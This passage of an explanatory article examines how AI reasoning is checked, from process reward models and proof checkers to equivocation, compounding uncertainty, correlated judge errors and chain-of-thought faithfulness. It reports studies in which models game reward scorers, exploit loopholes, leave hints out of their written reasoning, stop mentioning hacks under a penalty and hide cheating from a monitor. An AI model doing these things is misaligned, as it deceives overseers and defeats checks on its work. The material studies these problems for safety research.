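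They also compared verifiers trained on Lean's labels and on human labels, with the same small model and the same amount of training. The Hard2Verify scores below are for verdicts on whole solutions, where guessing would give 50:

| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lean's labels | 74.9 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without special training | 79.8 | 85.5 |
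| Claude Fable 5.1, without special training | 84.7 | 86.0 |

Training on Lean's labels worked better for long proofs, while training on human labels worked better for ProcessBench's short solutions, which resemble those in PRM800K. Lean also rejects any step with a missing justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a gap as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train a verifier on a judge model's labels for the same proofs, so part of the gain may come from the proofs rather than from Lean's labels.

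Even strong models have difficulty checking proofs in advanced mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts'. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. These proofs are harder than average because the researchers chose ones on which another model's verdicts varied. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found a similar bias toward accepting too much when models judged the steps of AI agents that use tools.

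### Learning to satisfy the scorer

Even choosing among solutions can exploit a scorer's mistakes. The more candidates there are, the more likely one is wrong in a way the scorer misses. *PRO-Step* (2026) tested this on questions that require looking up facts, with up to 128 chains of thought per question. Two existing process reward models often gave high scores to plausible chains with invented facts. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring chain, results got much worse as the number of candidates grew.

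Training increases this pressure, because the model that writes the solutions changes in response to the scores. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model gains reward without doing better at the intended task. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with step scores as the only reward. They tried two scorers.

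The average reward from a scorer called Skywork rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 during training. The model's solutions became elaborate, but it never solved more than about 4% of the problems. To measure the effect of style, the researchers had another model rephrase the solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, training raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395). The low accuracy suggests that little of the rest came from correct reasoning.

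The other scorer was the 7-billion-parameter version of Zhang and colleagues' reward model, which is much better than Skywork at finding errors on ProcessBench. Within 100 training updates, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

This sentence contains no mistake, so a scorer that looks for wrong steps does not penalise it. Similarly, Hoare's division program never returns a wrong result when y is 0, because it never finishes. Proving termination rules this out for a program. For the model, a reward that also required the right final answer would be enough. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining step checks with final-answer checks.

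The experiment is an extreme case, because such a small model could solve hardly any AIME problems to begin with and had no other reward to learn from. Wang, Li and colleagues improved accuracy with step scores, using easier problems and a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. But training can also go wrong in less extreme settings. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques, with a reward for resembling human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its reward for resembling human critiques rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell.

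### Rewards from tests and proof checkers

DeepSeek avoided learned scorers when it trained its first reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model rewarded for right answers and for using the required format. Software checked mathematics answers against known ones and ran the model's programs on test cases. During training, accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company rejected both outcome and process reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking in large training runs. An earlier version of the report, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), adds that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one is correct.

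Checking only the final answer leaves the reasoning unscored. For example, a model might write that 17 × 20 = 320 and 17 × 4 = 88, then add them to get 408. Both products are wrong, but the errors cancel and the solution earns the full reward. Program tests can similarly miss errors. The faulty division program passes a test with x = 3 and y = 5.

A proof checker covers all inputs, but its result depends on the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model with rewards from the verifier for Dafny, a programming language with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. The model quickly learned to earn more reward, but according to the study, this does not necessarily mean it got better at the intended tasks, partly because a program could earn some reward without passing verification.

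Models can exploit what these checks leave out too, even when the checks apply their rules reliably. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described rule-based rewards as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports a test of reward hacking in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from V3's base model by reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. This is only one pair of models, but in other cases models have exploited visible tests, stored answers and the timers that measure a program's speed.

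Some checks can also score individual steps without a learned model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) divides a task into operations and gives each a *contract*, a check based on the type of data the operation should return. A contract works like a simple assertion about the state after a step. If an operation should return a list of dates, software can confirm that every item is a date, but the contract does not check whether they are the right dates.

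### Current practice

Companies keep most details of how they train their best models secret. In published work, outcome rewards are the main method where software can check the answer, and step scores add less than they did in 2023. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) generated several solutions to each problem with DeepSeek-R1 and another strong reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and found that letting a process reward model choose among them was no better than taking the most frequent answer.

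The same study argues that training a model to solve problems also teaches it to judge steps. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found no such effect in a much smaller model. Training on final answers raised its accuracy on their validation problems from 30.0% to 47.5% but did not make it better at finding errors in proofs. The effect may require a larger model or longer training.

Proofs have no final answer to compare with a reference answer, so developers need some way to score the reasoning. Newer verifiers usually write an analysis before giving a verdict. DeepSeek used a learned verifier to train DeepSeekMath-V2 to write proofs in prose. According to *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026), that verifier's training included *meta-verification*, an extra check on its analysis.

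Kong and colleagues trained a verifier in a similar way, using about 2,000 expert analyses of proofs. Its reward depended on how closely its analysis matched the experts', so guessing the right verdict was not enough. To grade a proof, they ran the verifier eight times and accepted the proof only if the verifier accepted it every time. On new proofs, this procedure scored 82.1 for its verdicts, well above GPT-5.5's score. Because the experts' analyses are the standard, the method can only be as good as their reading of the proofs.

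## Why a chain of accepted prose steps can end in a false conclusion

Suppose a judge model accepts all twenty steps of a chain of thought. If the steps were program commands with proved triples, Hoare's rule of composition would establish the conclusion. The rule requires a proof of every triple, and each middle assertion must mean the same thing in the two steps it joins. In prose, a sentence can change meaning between steps, and the judge's verdicts are only probably right.

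### A bat in the cupboard

The following argument has two steps:

1. Tom bought a bat for playing cricket and put it in the cupboard, so there is a bat in the cupboard.
2. There is a bat in the cupboard, and bats are mammals, so there is a mammal in the cupboard.

A judge that sees only the first step will take the bat to be a piece of wood, while one that sees only the second will take it to be an animal. Both steps are valid on those readings, but the conclusion is false. The sentence "there is a bat in the cupboard" links the steps as a middle assertion would, but it means something different in each. The meaning of a program variable such as r can't change in this way, because the language's definition gives it the same meaning in both assertions.

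Philosophers call this *equivocation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of arguing that death is happiness because both are the end of life. "End" means finish when applied to death and purpose when applied to happiness.

Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, argues that equivocation is a fault in the premises more than in the logic. In the example, bats are mammals and Tom put a bat in the cupboard, so Tom put a mammal in the cupboard. If "bat" has one meaning throughout, the argument is valid, but nobody has good reason to believe all its premises. Wooden bats are not mammals, and Tom did not put an animal in the cupboard. Checking the steps separately hides this, because each judge can choose the reading that makes its own step true.

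Stoneham also discusses a case that is harder to spot, the argument that people unavoidably differ, so equality is impossible, and socialism is therefore mistaken because it presupposes equality. "Equality" could mean the same outcomes for everyone or the same treatment. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether the meaning has changed, and so has to ask what reasons the arguer has for each premise.

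A phrase can shift in meaning between steps even when none of its words has two dictionary meanings. *Burleigh's Paradox* (2007) analyses an argument that the logician Walter Burleigh discussed around 1323. If I call you an ass, I call you an animal. If I call you an animal, I speak truly. So if I call you an ass, I speak truly. On one analysis, "I speak truly" is incomplete. It means that I speak truly in calling you an animal in the second premise, and in calling you an ass in the conclusion.

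A term's meaning can shift over several steps without a visible change in any of them. Saldivar and Slivinski give this as an example of an error that Theoria can miss.

### One grain fewer

A vague word can cause the same trouble without having two separate meanings. A million grains of wheat make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap seems to leave a heap. If so, then 999,999 grains make a heap, and 999,998 grains, and eventually one grain. This is the *sorites paradox*, from the Greek word for heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) presents it both as a long chain of single steps and as a proof by mathematical induction. The second version is easy to write as a program:

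```
n := 1,000,000
while n > 1 do
    n := n − 1
```

A loop that removes one grain from a heap on each pass could have the invariant "n grains make a heap." The invariant holds at the start, and each pass seems to preserve it. But when the loop stops, n is 1, so the invariant implies that a single grain makes a heap. The program is precise and the induction is the one Floyd used, so the fault lies in the assertion.

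If someone defines a heap as at least 10,000 grains, the verification condition fails at n = 10,000, because one more pass leaves 9,999 grains. But few people would accept that "heap" meant this all along, and philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the original argument. Some hold that "heap" has an exact boundary that nobody can discover, so one step is false but no checker could know which. *Supervaluationists* consider every acceptable way of making the word precise. Each makes exactly one step false, but which step that is depends on the definition. They conclude that some step is false, although it isn't true of any particular step that it is the false one.

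A judge who looks at the step from "10,000 grains make a heap" to "9,999 grains make a heap" has no good reason to reject it. A model's chain of thought can go wrong in the same way when it repeatedly uses words such as "roughly". If 100 is roughly 101, and 101 is roughly 102, a chain of such steps can end in the conclusion that 100 is roughly 200.

### Twenty premises at 99%

Now suppose that every word keeps its meaning and every step is valid, but the premises are slightly uncertain. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes each statement in a new book. Readers have found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the preface says that this one must contain some too. These beliefs cannot all be true, but Makinson tentatively concluded that each can be rational even though the whole set is not. Similarly, if a checker accepts every step it rates 99%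 likely to be correct, each acceptance can be reasonable even though a long chain of such steps is likely to contain an error.

The logician Ernest Adams, writing with Levine in 1975, defined the *uncertainty* of a claim as the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises, which limits how much doubt can build up. Patrick Suppes first established this in 1966, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013).

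If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one premise must be false. The probability that at least one premise is false is never more than the sum of the premises' individual probabilities of being false, so the conclusion's probability of being false can't exceed that sum either. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates this with two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, in a matchbox of length 1. The matches must overlap by at least 0.7, so two premises with those probabilities are both true with a probability of at least 0.7.

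Twenty premises at 0.99 each have uncertainties that add up to 0.20, so Adams's bound guarantees only that the conclusion's probability is at least 0.80. A lottery with 100 tickets and one winner reaches this limit. Each of the first twenty tickets has a 0.99 chance of losing, and the chance that they all lose is 0.80. If the premises were independent, the chance that all twenty are true would be 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. With 100 premises at 0.99, the bound guarantees nothing, and in the lottery it is certainly false that all 100 tickets lose.

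The bound is a worst case, since a conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. It also applies only to valid arguments. In Edgington's example, Mary has a 90% chance of getting a higher mark than John, and John has an 80% chance of getting a higher mark than Sue. Mary must then have at least a 70% chance of getting a higher mark than Sue. But if these are the probabilities of winning tennis matches, they imply nothing about whether Mary will beat Sue, because Mary can beat John and John can beat Sue while Sue beats Mary.

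### A judge that makes mistakes

The judge also makes errors. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps and its errors are independent. It accepts a sound chain of twenty steps only if it accepts every step, which happens with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. For 100 steps, the probability is about 13%.

Suppose also that the judge accepts 5% of false steps. It then accepts about 3.4% of chains that contain exactly one false step. This is less than 5% because the judge sometimes rejects a sound step in the same chain.

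How much a user can trust an accepted chain depends on what share of all the chains checked are faulty. If 500 of 1,000 twenty-step chains are sound and the other 500 each contain one false step, the judge accepts about 334 sound chains and 17 faulty ones, so about 5% of the accepted chains are faulty. If 900 are faulty, it accepts about 67 sound chains and 31 faulty ones, so nearly a third of the accepted chains are faulty.

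A sound proof checker, apart from faults in the checker itself, never passes a bad step, however many steps there are.

### Shared blind spots

Real judges tend to repeat the same mistakes rather than err independently. If all the wrong rejections fall in the same few chains, perhaps because the judge tends to reject one style of writing, it could accept up to 98% of sound chains, instead of the 67% expected with independent errors. If the wrong rejections are spread out as much as possible, it could accept only 60%, because the error rates of the steps add up, as in Adams's bound.

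When a step is false, a judge's consistent mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. A judge with a 5% miss rate might always miss one kind of error, such as a forgotten condition in a theorem, and catch every other kind. If 40% of a particular model's mistakes are of that kind, the judge misses 40% of that model's mistakes, and running the judge again won't catch them.

Kong and colleagues' rule that all eight runs of their verifier must accept a proof shows how much repetition helps in practice. The last column below shows what would have happened if the runs had been independent, with the same error rates for every proof:

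| | One run | Eight runs | Eight independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 79.4% | 19% |
| Invalid proofs rejected | 77.0% | 85.0% | almost 100% |

The extra runs caught some more errors, but far fewer than independent runs would have, because the verifier mostly repeated its verdicts. For the same reason, it still accepted most of the valid proofs.

Using several models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail on the same pairs. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

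9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

By this formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

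Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the difficulty of the pairs explained only a small part of the correlation. The models are also older than current ones, but current models' errors may be no less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture.

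The model that judges a chain of thought can also miss the same errors as the model that wrote it. *QED* (2026), a system for proving open problems, first used the same model to write and check proofs. The model often missed subtle flaws in its own work, even when it wrote and checked the proofs in separate calls. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models in economic theory, points out that if the proposer and the verifier both treat a false lemma as true, the error goes undetected.

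### Shorter chains and fixed definitions

Shorter chains accumulate less error. With ten steps instead of twenty, the judge above accepts 82% of sound chains instead of 67%. But merging two steps into one doesn't remove any premises, so Adams's bound doesn't change. Merging also gives the judge a harder step to check, and Fang and colleagues' experiments with number triangles showed that a model can quickly lose track.

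It is better to remove premises the argument doesn't need, or to add support for the weak ones. Adams proved a stricter version of his bound that ignores irrelevant premises and gives less weight to premises that can substitute for each other. For example, suppose a traveller will arrive today if either of two trains runs, and each train has a 10% chance of cancellation. Adding the uncertainties gives an upper limit of 20% on the chance of not arriving. The stricter version gives each train's uncertainty half the weight, so the limit is 10%.

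Defining terms at the start of an argument guards against changes in their meaning. If "roughly equal" means "at most 1 apart", then a hundred such steps establish only that the first and last numbers are at most 100 apart, not that 100 is roughly equal to 200. But defining "ass" and "animal" wouldn't fix Burleigh's argument. The writer has to complete the phrase "I speak truly" each time by adding what is truly said, just as a programmer has to write out the whole middle assertion.

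Stoneham explains why definitions can't prevent every equivocation. One person meets John Doe at parties and another reads his books. They can agree that "John Doe" will always refer to the same man, but that agreement helps only if they already know that the guest and the author are the same person. In a formal language, by contrast, each symbol has one meaning by stipulation.

### Different checkers and a check of the whole

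Combining different kinds of checker is meant to deal with shared blind spots. If two judges had independent errors at the rates above, and both had to approve each step, only 0.25% of false steps would pass. But the pair would accept 45% of sound twenty-step chains.

Two checkers that work differently may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge, at grading against written criteria. Their errors were correlated, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study could not establish whether the overlap came from similar training, overly literal reading, unstated conventions or something else.

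A proof checker such as Lean is very different from a judge model, but it can't check whether the formal statement is the right one. The system in *Grading the Graders* had a similar problem when the model under test supplied the verification condition. The judge checked the condition correctly, but the condition itself could be wrong.

A check of the whole argument targets errors that aren't visible in any single step, including changes of meaning. The best evidence that it adds to local checks is Saldivar and Slivinski's finding that step-by-step and whole-answer judges mostly failed on different questions. But judges that read the whole argument still miss many errors. GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' test. In 25 of them, the error was structural, such as an incomplete argument or a wrong reference to an earlier step. Another 74 had reasoning errors, a category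 that includes miscalculations and false claims that a local check might have caught.

A judge that assesses a whole proof can also accept an invalid one because it looks rigorous. Sun found that such a judge accepted two invalid proofs, both of which used a rigorous style to present false mathematics that was unfamiliar to the model. The step-by-step method exposed both by requiring a proof or citation.

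A judge of the whole chain may therefore do better with a specific task than with a general request to find mistakes. Stoneham's account of equivocation suggests comparing the reasons for each use of an important word. In the argument about Tom's cupboard, we believe there is a bat in it because Tom bought one for cricket, which is no reason to believe that the bat is a mammal.

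## Whether the checked text shows how the model reached its answer

Even if every step of a chain of thought is correct, the model may have reached its answer in some other way. A short program can have the same fault. The lines that begin with # are comments, notes for human readers that the computer ignores:

```
# 17 − 5 = 12, 12 − 5 = 7 and 7 − 5 = 2.
# That makes three subtractions, so the quotient is 3.
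q := 3;  r := 2
```

Both comments are true, and they show that 3 is the right quotient. But the program never subtracts anything, and it would set q to 3 even if the comments were wrong. By contrast, the computer evaluates a run-time assertion such as 17 = r + 5·q with the actual values of r and q. If a programmer changed q := 3 to q := 4, the assertion would fail, while the comments would stay as they are.

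A chain of thought is *faithful* if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition that Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) take from Jacovi and Goldberg in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Faithful reasoning can be wrong, as when a model miscalculates 17 × 20 as 320, writes that down and relies on it. A flawless calculation is unfaithful if the model wrote it after guessing the answer.

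A chain of thought is more than a comment because the computation uses the text as a variable, as in the greedy decoding program described earlier. But an assertion about this variable can only test which words it contains. If a model writes "r is now 12", its next words may depend on that sentence heavily, slightly or not at all.

### Justification and explanation

One purpose of checking a chain of thought is to learn whether its conclusion is justified. A valid proof from true premises justifies its conclusion, regardless of who wrote it or how they found it. If a model first guesses that n² is divisible by 4 whenever n is even, and only then writes n = 2k and n² = 4k², the proof still justifies the conclusion.

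Another purpose is to learn what drove the model, which requires the written reasoning to be faithful. Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications. The model rejects an applicant and writes that her income is below the bank's minimum, which is true and is sufficient grounds for rejection under the bank's rules. If the model in fact rejected her because of her postcode, the rejection is still justified, but the bank will wrongly expect the model to approve her neighbour, who has the same postcode and earns plenty. A step-by-step check cannot reveal this problem because every written step is correct.

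Researchers often treat a chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this, estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

Program-aided reasoning avoids part of the problem. In the earlier example of the ten pens, the interpreter computed the price from the model's code, so the code certainly produced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a similar method, Faithful CoT, as faithful by construction, but notes that it does not extend to open-ended reasoning that can't be expressed in symbols. Running the code doesn't show why the model wrote it. A model that had seen "$8" in an answer key could write a program to arrive at 8.

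### Hints that models leave out

Researchers seldom know a model's real reasons for an answer, so they introduce one themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers can check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains the logic of the test. If a question influenced the answer only through the written reasoning, similar reasoning should lead to the same answer. Here the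 answer changed with a feature that the reasoning didn't mention, so the feature must have influenced the answer in some other way.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length was not evidence that an explanation was complete.

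Young applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 open models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The models answered 498 questions in 41,832 runs, enough for each model to answer every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged them 39.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%. A model's family and training method were better predictors of this rate than its size.

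Acknowledgment rates also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of the "consistency" hints and 53.9% of the "sycophancy" hints, which appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user. Another study in Young's summary, by Cornish and Rogers, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones, possibly because a helpful hint agrees with the rest of the model's reasoning and leaves no conflict to discuss.

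These percentages depend on how the responses are classified and which text is examined. Young classified the responses in the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the resulting rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought contained an acknowledgment of the hint, compared with only 28.6% of the final answers shown to the user. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. That may be too strong, since a final answer is a summary and leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

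*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that incompleteness explains part of the apparent unfaithfulness of chains of thought. If a model used both a hint and its own knowledge but mentioned only its knowledge, it left something out without writing anything false. The omission can still be serious for someone who wants an explanation, as the bank's postcode example shows.

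An unmentioned hint resembles a hidden premise, since the model's real reasoning may have been "the hint points to C, and the hint is right, so C". Theoria and similar methods look for premises that the written argument needs, so they will not find the hint if the argument is valid without it.

### Changing a step to see whether the answer changes

You can tell a comment from a variable by changing it and seeing whether the program's result changes. If a programmer changes the first comment above to "17 − 5 = 11", the program still sets q to 3. But if someone uses a debugger to change r from 12 to 13 after the first pass of Hoare's division program, the remainder comes out as 3 instead of 2.

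Lanham and colleagues did the equivalent with chains of thought. They used a model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and generated 100 chains of thought for each question. They then altered these chains in four ways:

- They cut the text off after each sentence and asked for an answer at that point.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
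- They replaced the whole text with dots.
- They had a model paraphrase the beginning, then let the original model continue.

In one example, a number in the model's written reasoning clearly affected its answer. The question said that 30% of a population own at least one television, and that 24% of those people own at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

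On other questions, the model mostly ignored such changes. The last two columns below would be 0 if an alteration never changed the answer, and they rise the more often it did:

| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Effect of cutting the text | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic exam (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
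| Mixed subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain of thought changed the model's answer on more than 60% of the algebra problems, but on fewer than 10% of the questions in the three sets it affected least. The answers depended on the written reasoning much more in algebra than in easy science, where the text was more like a comment in a program, which has no effect on the output.

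The other two alterations tested whether the text helps for reasons unrelated to its meaning. The dots gave the model just as much extra computation as the reasoning, but they didn't improve its accuracy. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the model probably wasn't storing information in its exact wording.

A low score on these measurements may show only that the questions were easy, because a model that can answer 96% of them unaided has little need for written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examines this problem and tests whether the results hold for other families of models. A model may also correct a planted mistake and keep its original answer, which would give it a low score even though it had taken the step into account.

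A high score shows that the answer depends on the text, but the model may still have left out other influences. In the television example, the model used the written 20%, but someone reading the altered chain wouldn't learn why it then chose 4.67% over 7.2%, which is slightly closer to 6%.

### When the model needs to write

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that on hard enough problems, a model has to use its chain of thought. Their argument concerns the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models:

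1. For each token, a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers, always from earlier layers to later ones.
2. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it again.
3. A calculation with more dependent steps than the layers can handle must therefore pass through the text.

Suppose a model can do ten dependent steps in one pass through its layers before it has to write a token. A calculation with 50 such steps then takes at least five passes, so the model has to write at least four tokens along the way. The text serves as working memory, like the line of carries in Turing's sum.

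Korbak and colleagues expect that people can usually understand what a model writes down, because models learn from human language and tend to use words in the ordinary way. The argument does not guarantee this, and they accept that a model could give its tokens private meanings, or write out harmless reasoning while the reasoning that matters stays inside its layers.

A model may think out loud because the problem requires it (necessity) or because it tends to do so (propensity). A model that is given a hint can pick the hinted option without working anything out. Tests with simple hints are therefore weak evidence about problems where the model needs its chain of thought as working memory. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated Anthropic's hint tests and made harder versions. When a model had to reason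 at length to use the hint, METR found that its chain of thought was almost always faithful. A detector could also identify the use of hints with high accuracy, even when the chain of thought was unfaithful.

METR suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning, rather than as a narrative about its thinking. A person's scratch paper may not contain every thought, but a reader can often tell what problem the person was working on. Many researchers now ask about *monitorability*. *Technical primer* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines this as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that a judge model can apply. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the text, and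 *coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

Coverage is closer to Hoare's standard than to faithfulness. A model that guessed an answer and then wrote a clear, complete derivation would score well on both measures.

The necessity argument has also weakened as models have improved, because it covers only problems that a model can't solve without writing. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems this way that would take the student up to about 6 minutes, as the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), the AISI paper on these tests, concludes that many properties that make models monitorable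 are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

The first premise of the argument may also stop being true. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth". A model with recurrent depth generally runs information through the same layers several times before writing a token, so the number of layers no longer fixes the number of steps. The model can then keep its working memory in numbers that no reader sees. The reports don't establish how much of GPT-6 Astra's result comes from this technique.

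### Google's accidental penalty

Training can make written reasoning less informative even if the model's design stays the same. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, or reward hacks, to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that this was a small run and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

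| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | rose by 26% |
| Hacking-related terms | fell by 61% |
| Share of hacks that the model didn't mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The signs of hacking in the solutions increased, although someone who only counted the terms would have thought the penalty was working. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its hacks would have missed about one in nine hacks at the start of training and more than one in three at the end.

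In a comparable run where the written reasoning was hidden from the system that gave the penalties, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty on the text caused the decline, but it does not show that the model was trying to deceive anyone. Reinforcement learning makes penalised outputs less likely, and a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hack avoids the penalty whether or not the model still hacks. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise its models' written reasoning.

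### Rewarding steps that pass a check

A developer who rewards valid steps, for example with a process reward model, may create the same pressure. Suppose a model finds a note that gives the answer as C. The faithful sentence would be "The note gives the answer as C, so the answer is C." A good step checker should reject this, because the note could be wrong. If the model writes a valid derivation of C instead, it receives the reward. The model may have stopped relying on the note, as the developer wants, or it may have used the note to choose C and then written the derivation. The chain of thought can be identical in both cases, and would then receive the same reward.

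How much this matters depends on the purpose of the check. If Lean accepts the derivation and the formal statement matches the question, C is correct regardless of how the model reached it. But if the check is meant to show whether the model relies on notes it shouldn't be reading, training has removed the evidence. The problem is worse when the checker is a judge model, because the model being checked may learn to write invalid derivations that pass, which neither justify the answer nor explain how the model reached it.

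Google's result does not establish that rewards for valid steps have this effect. Google penalized shortcuts rather than errors in reasoning, and the evidence comes from one small run and a comparison. Korbak and colleagues list supervising reasoning steps as a possible threat to monitorability, but they also write that it could make models reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They consider the balance between these effects an open question.

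Leaving the reasoning unscored avoids the direct pressure, but the reasoning may still be unfaithful. Chen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for outcomes alone. According to Young's summary, when this training led the models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Korbak and colleagues point out that rewarding the final answer can also affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both.

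Training can also push in the other direction. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output that follows. For each prompt, they sample several chains of thought with their outputs, and calculate how probable each output would be after each of the chains. The reward is:

(log of the output's probability after its own chain − log of its average probability after all the chains) ÷ length of the output

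Suppose the one-token output "C" has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after the only other chain. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59 with natural logarithms. If the probability is 0.9 after both chains, the reward is 0, and the output doesn't depend on which of the two chains the model wrote, just as q doesn't depend on the comments in the program at the start of this section.

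A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code, so Anwar and colleagues also limit how much training can change the outputs that follow a given chain of thought. They tested the method on a small model they had trained to cheat on programming tests and hide the cheating from a monitor. The monitor, which read only the chain of thought, caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% afterwards. False alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the limit, the monitor caught 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1%.
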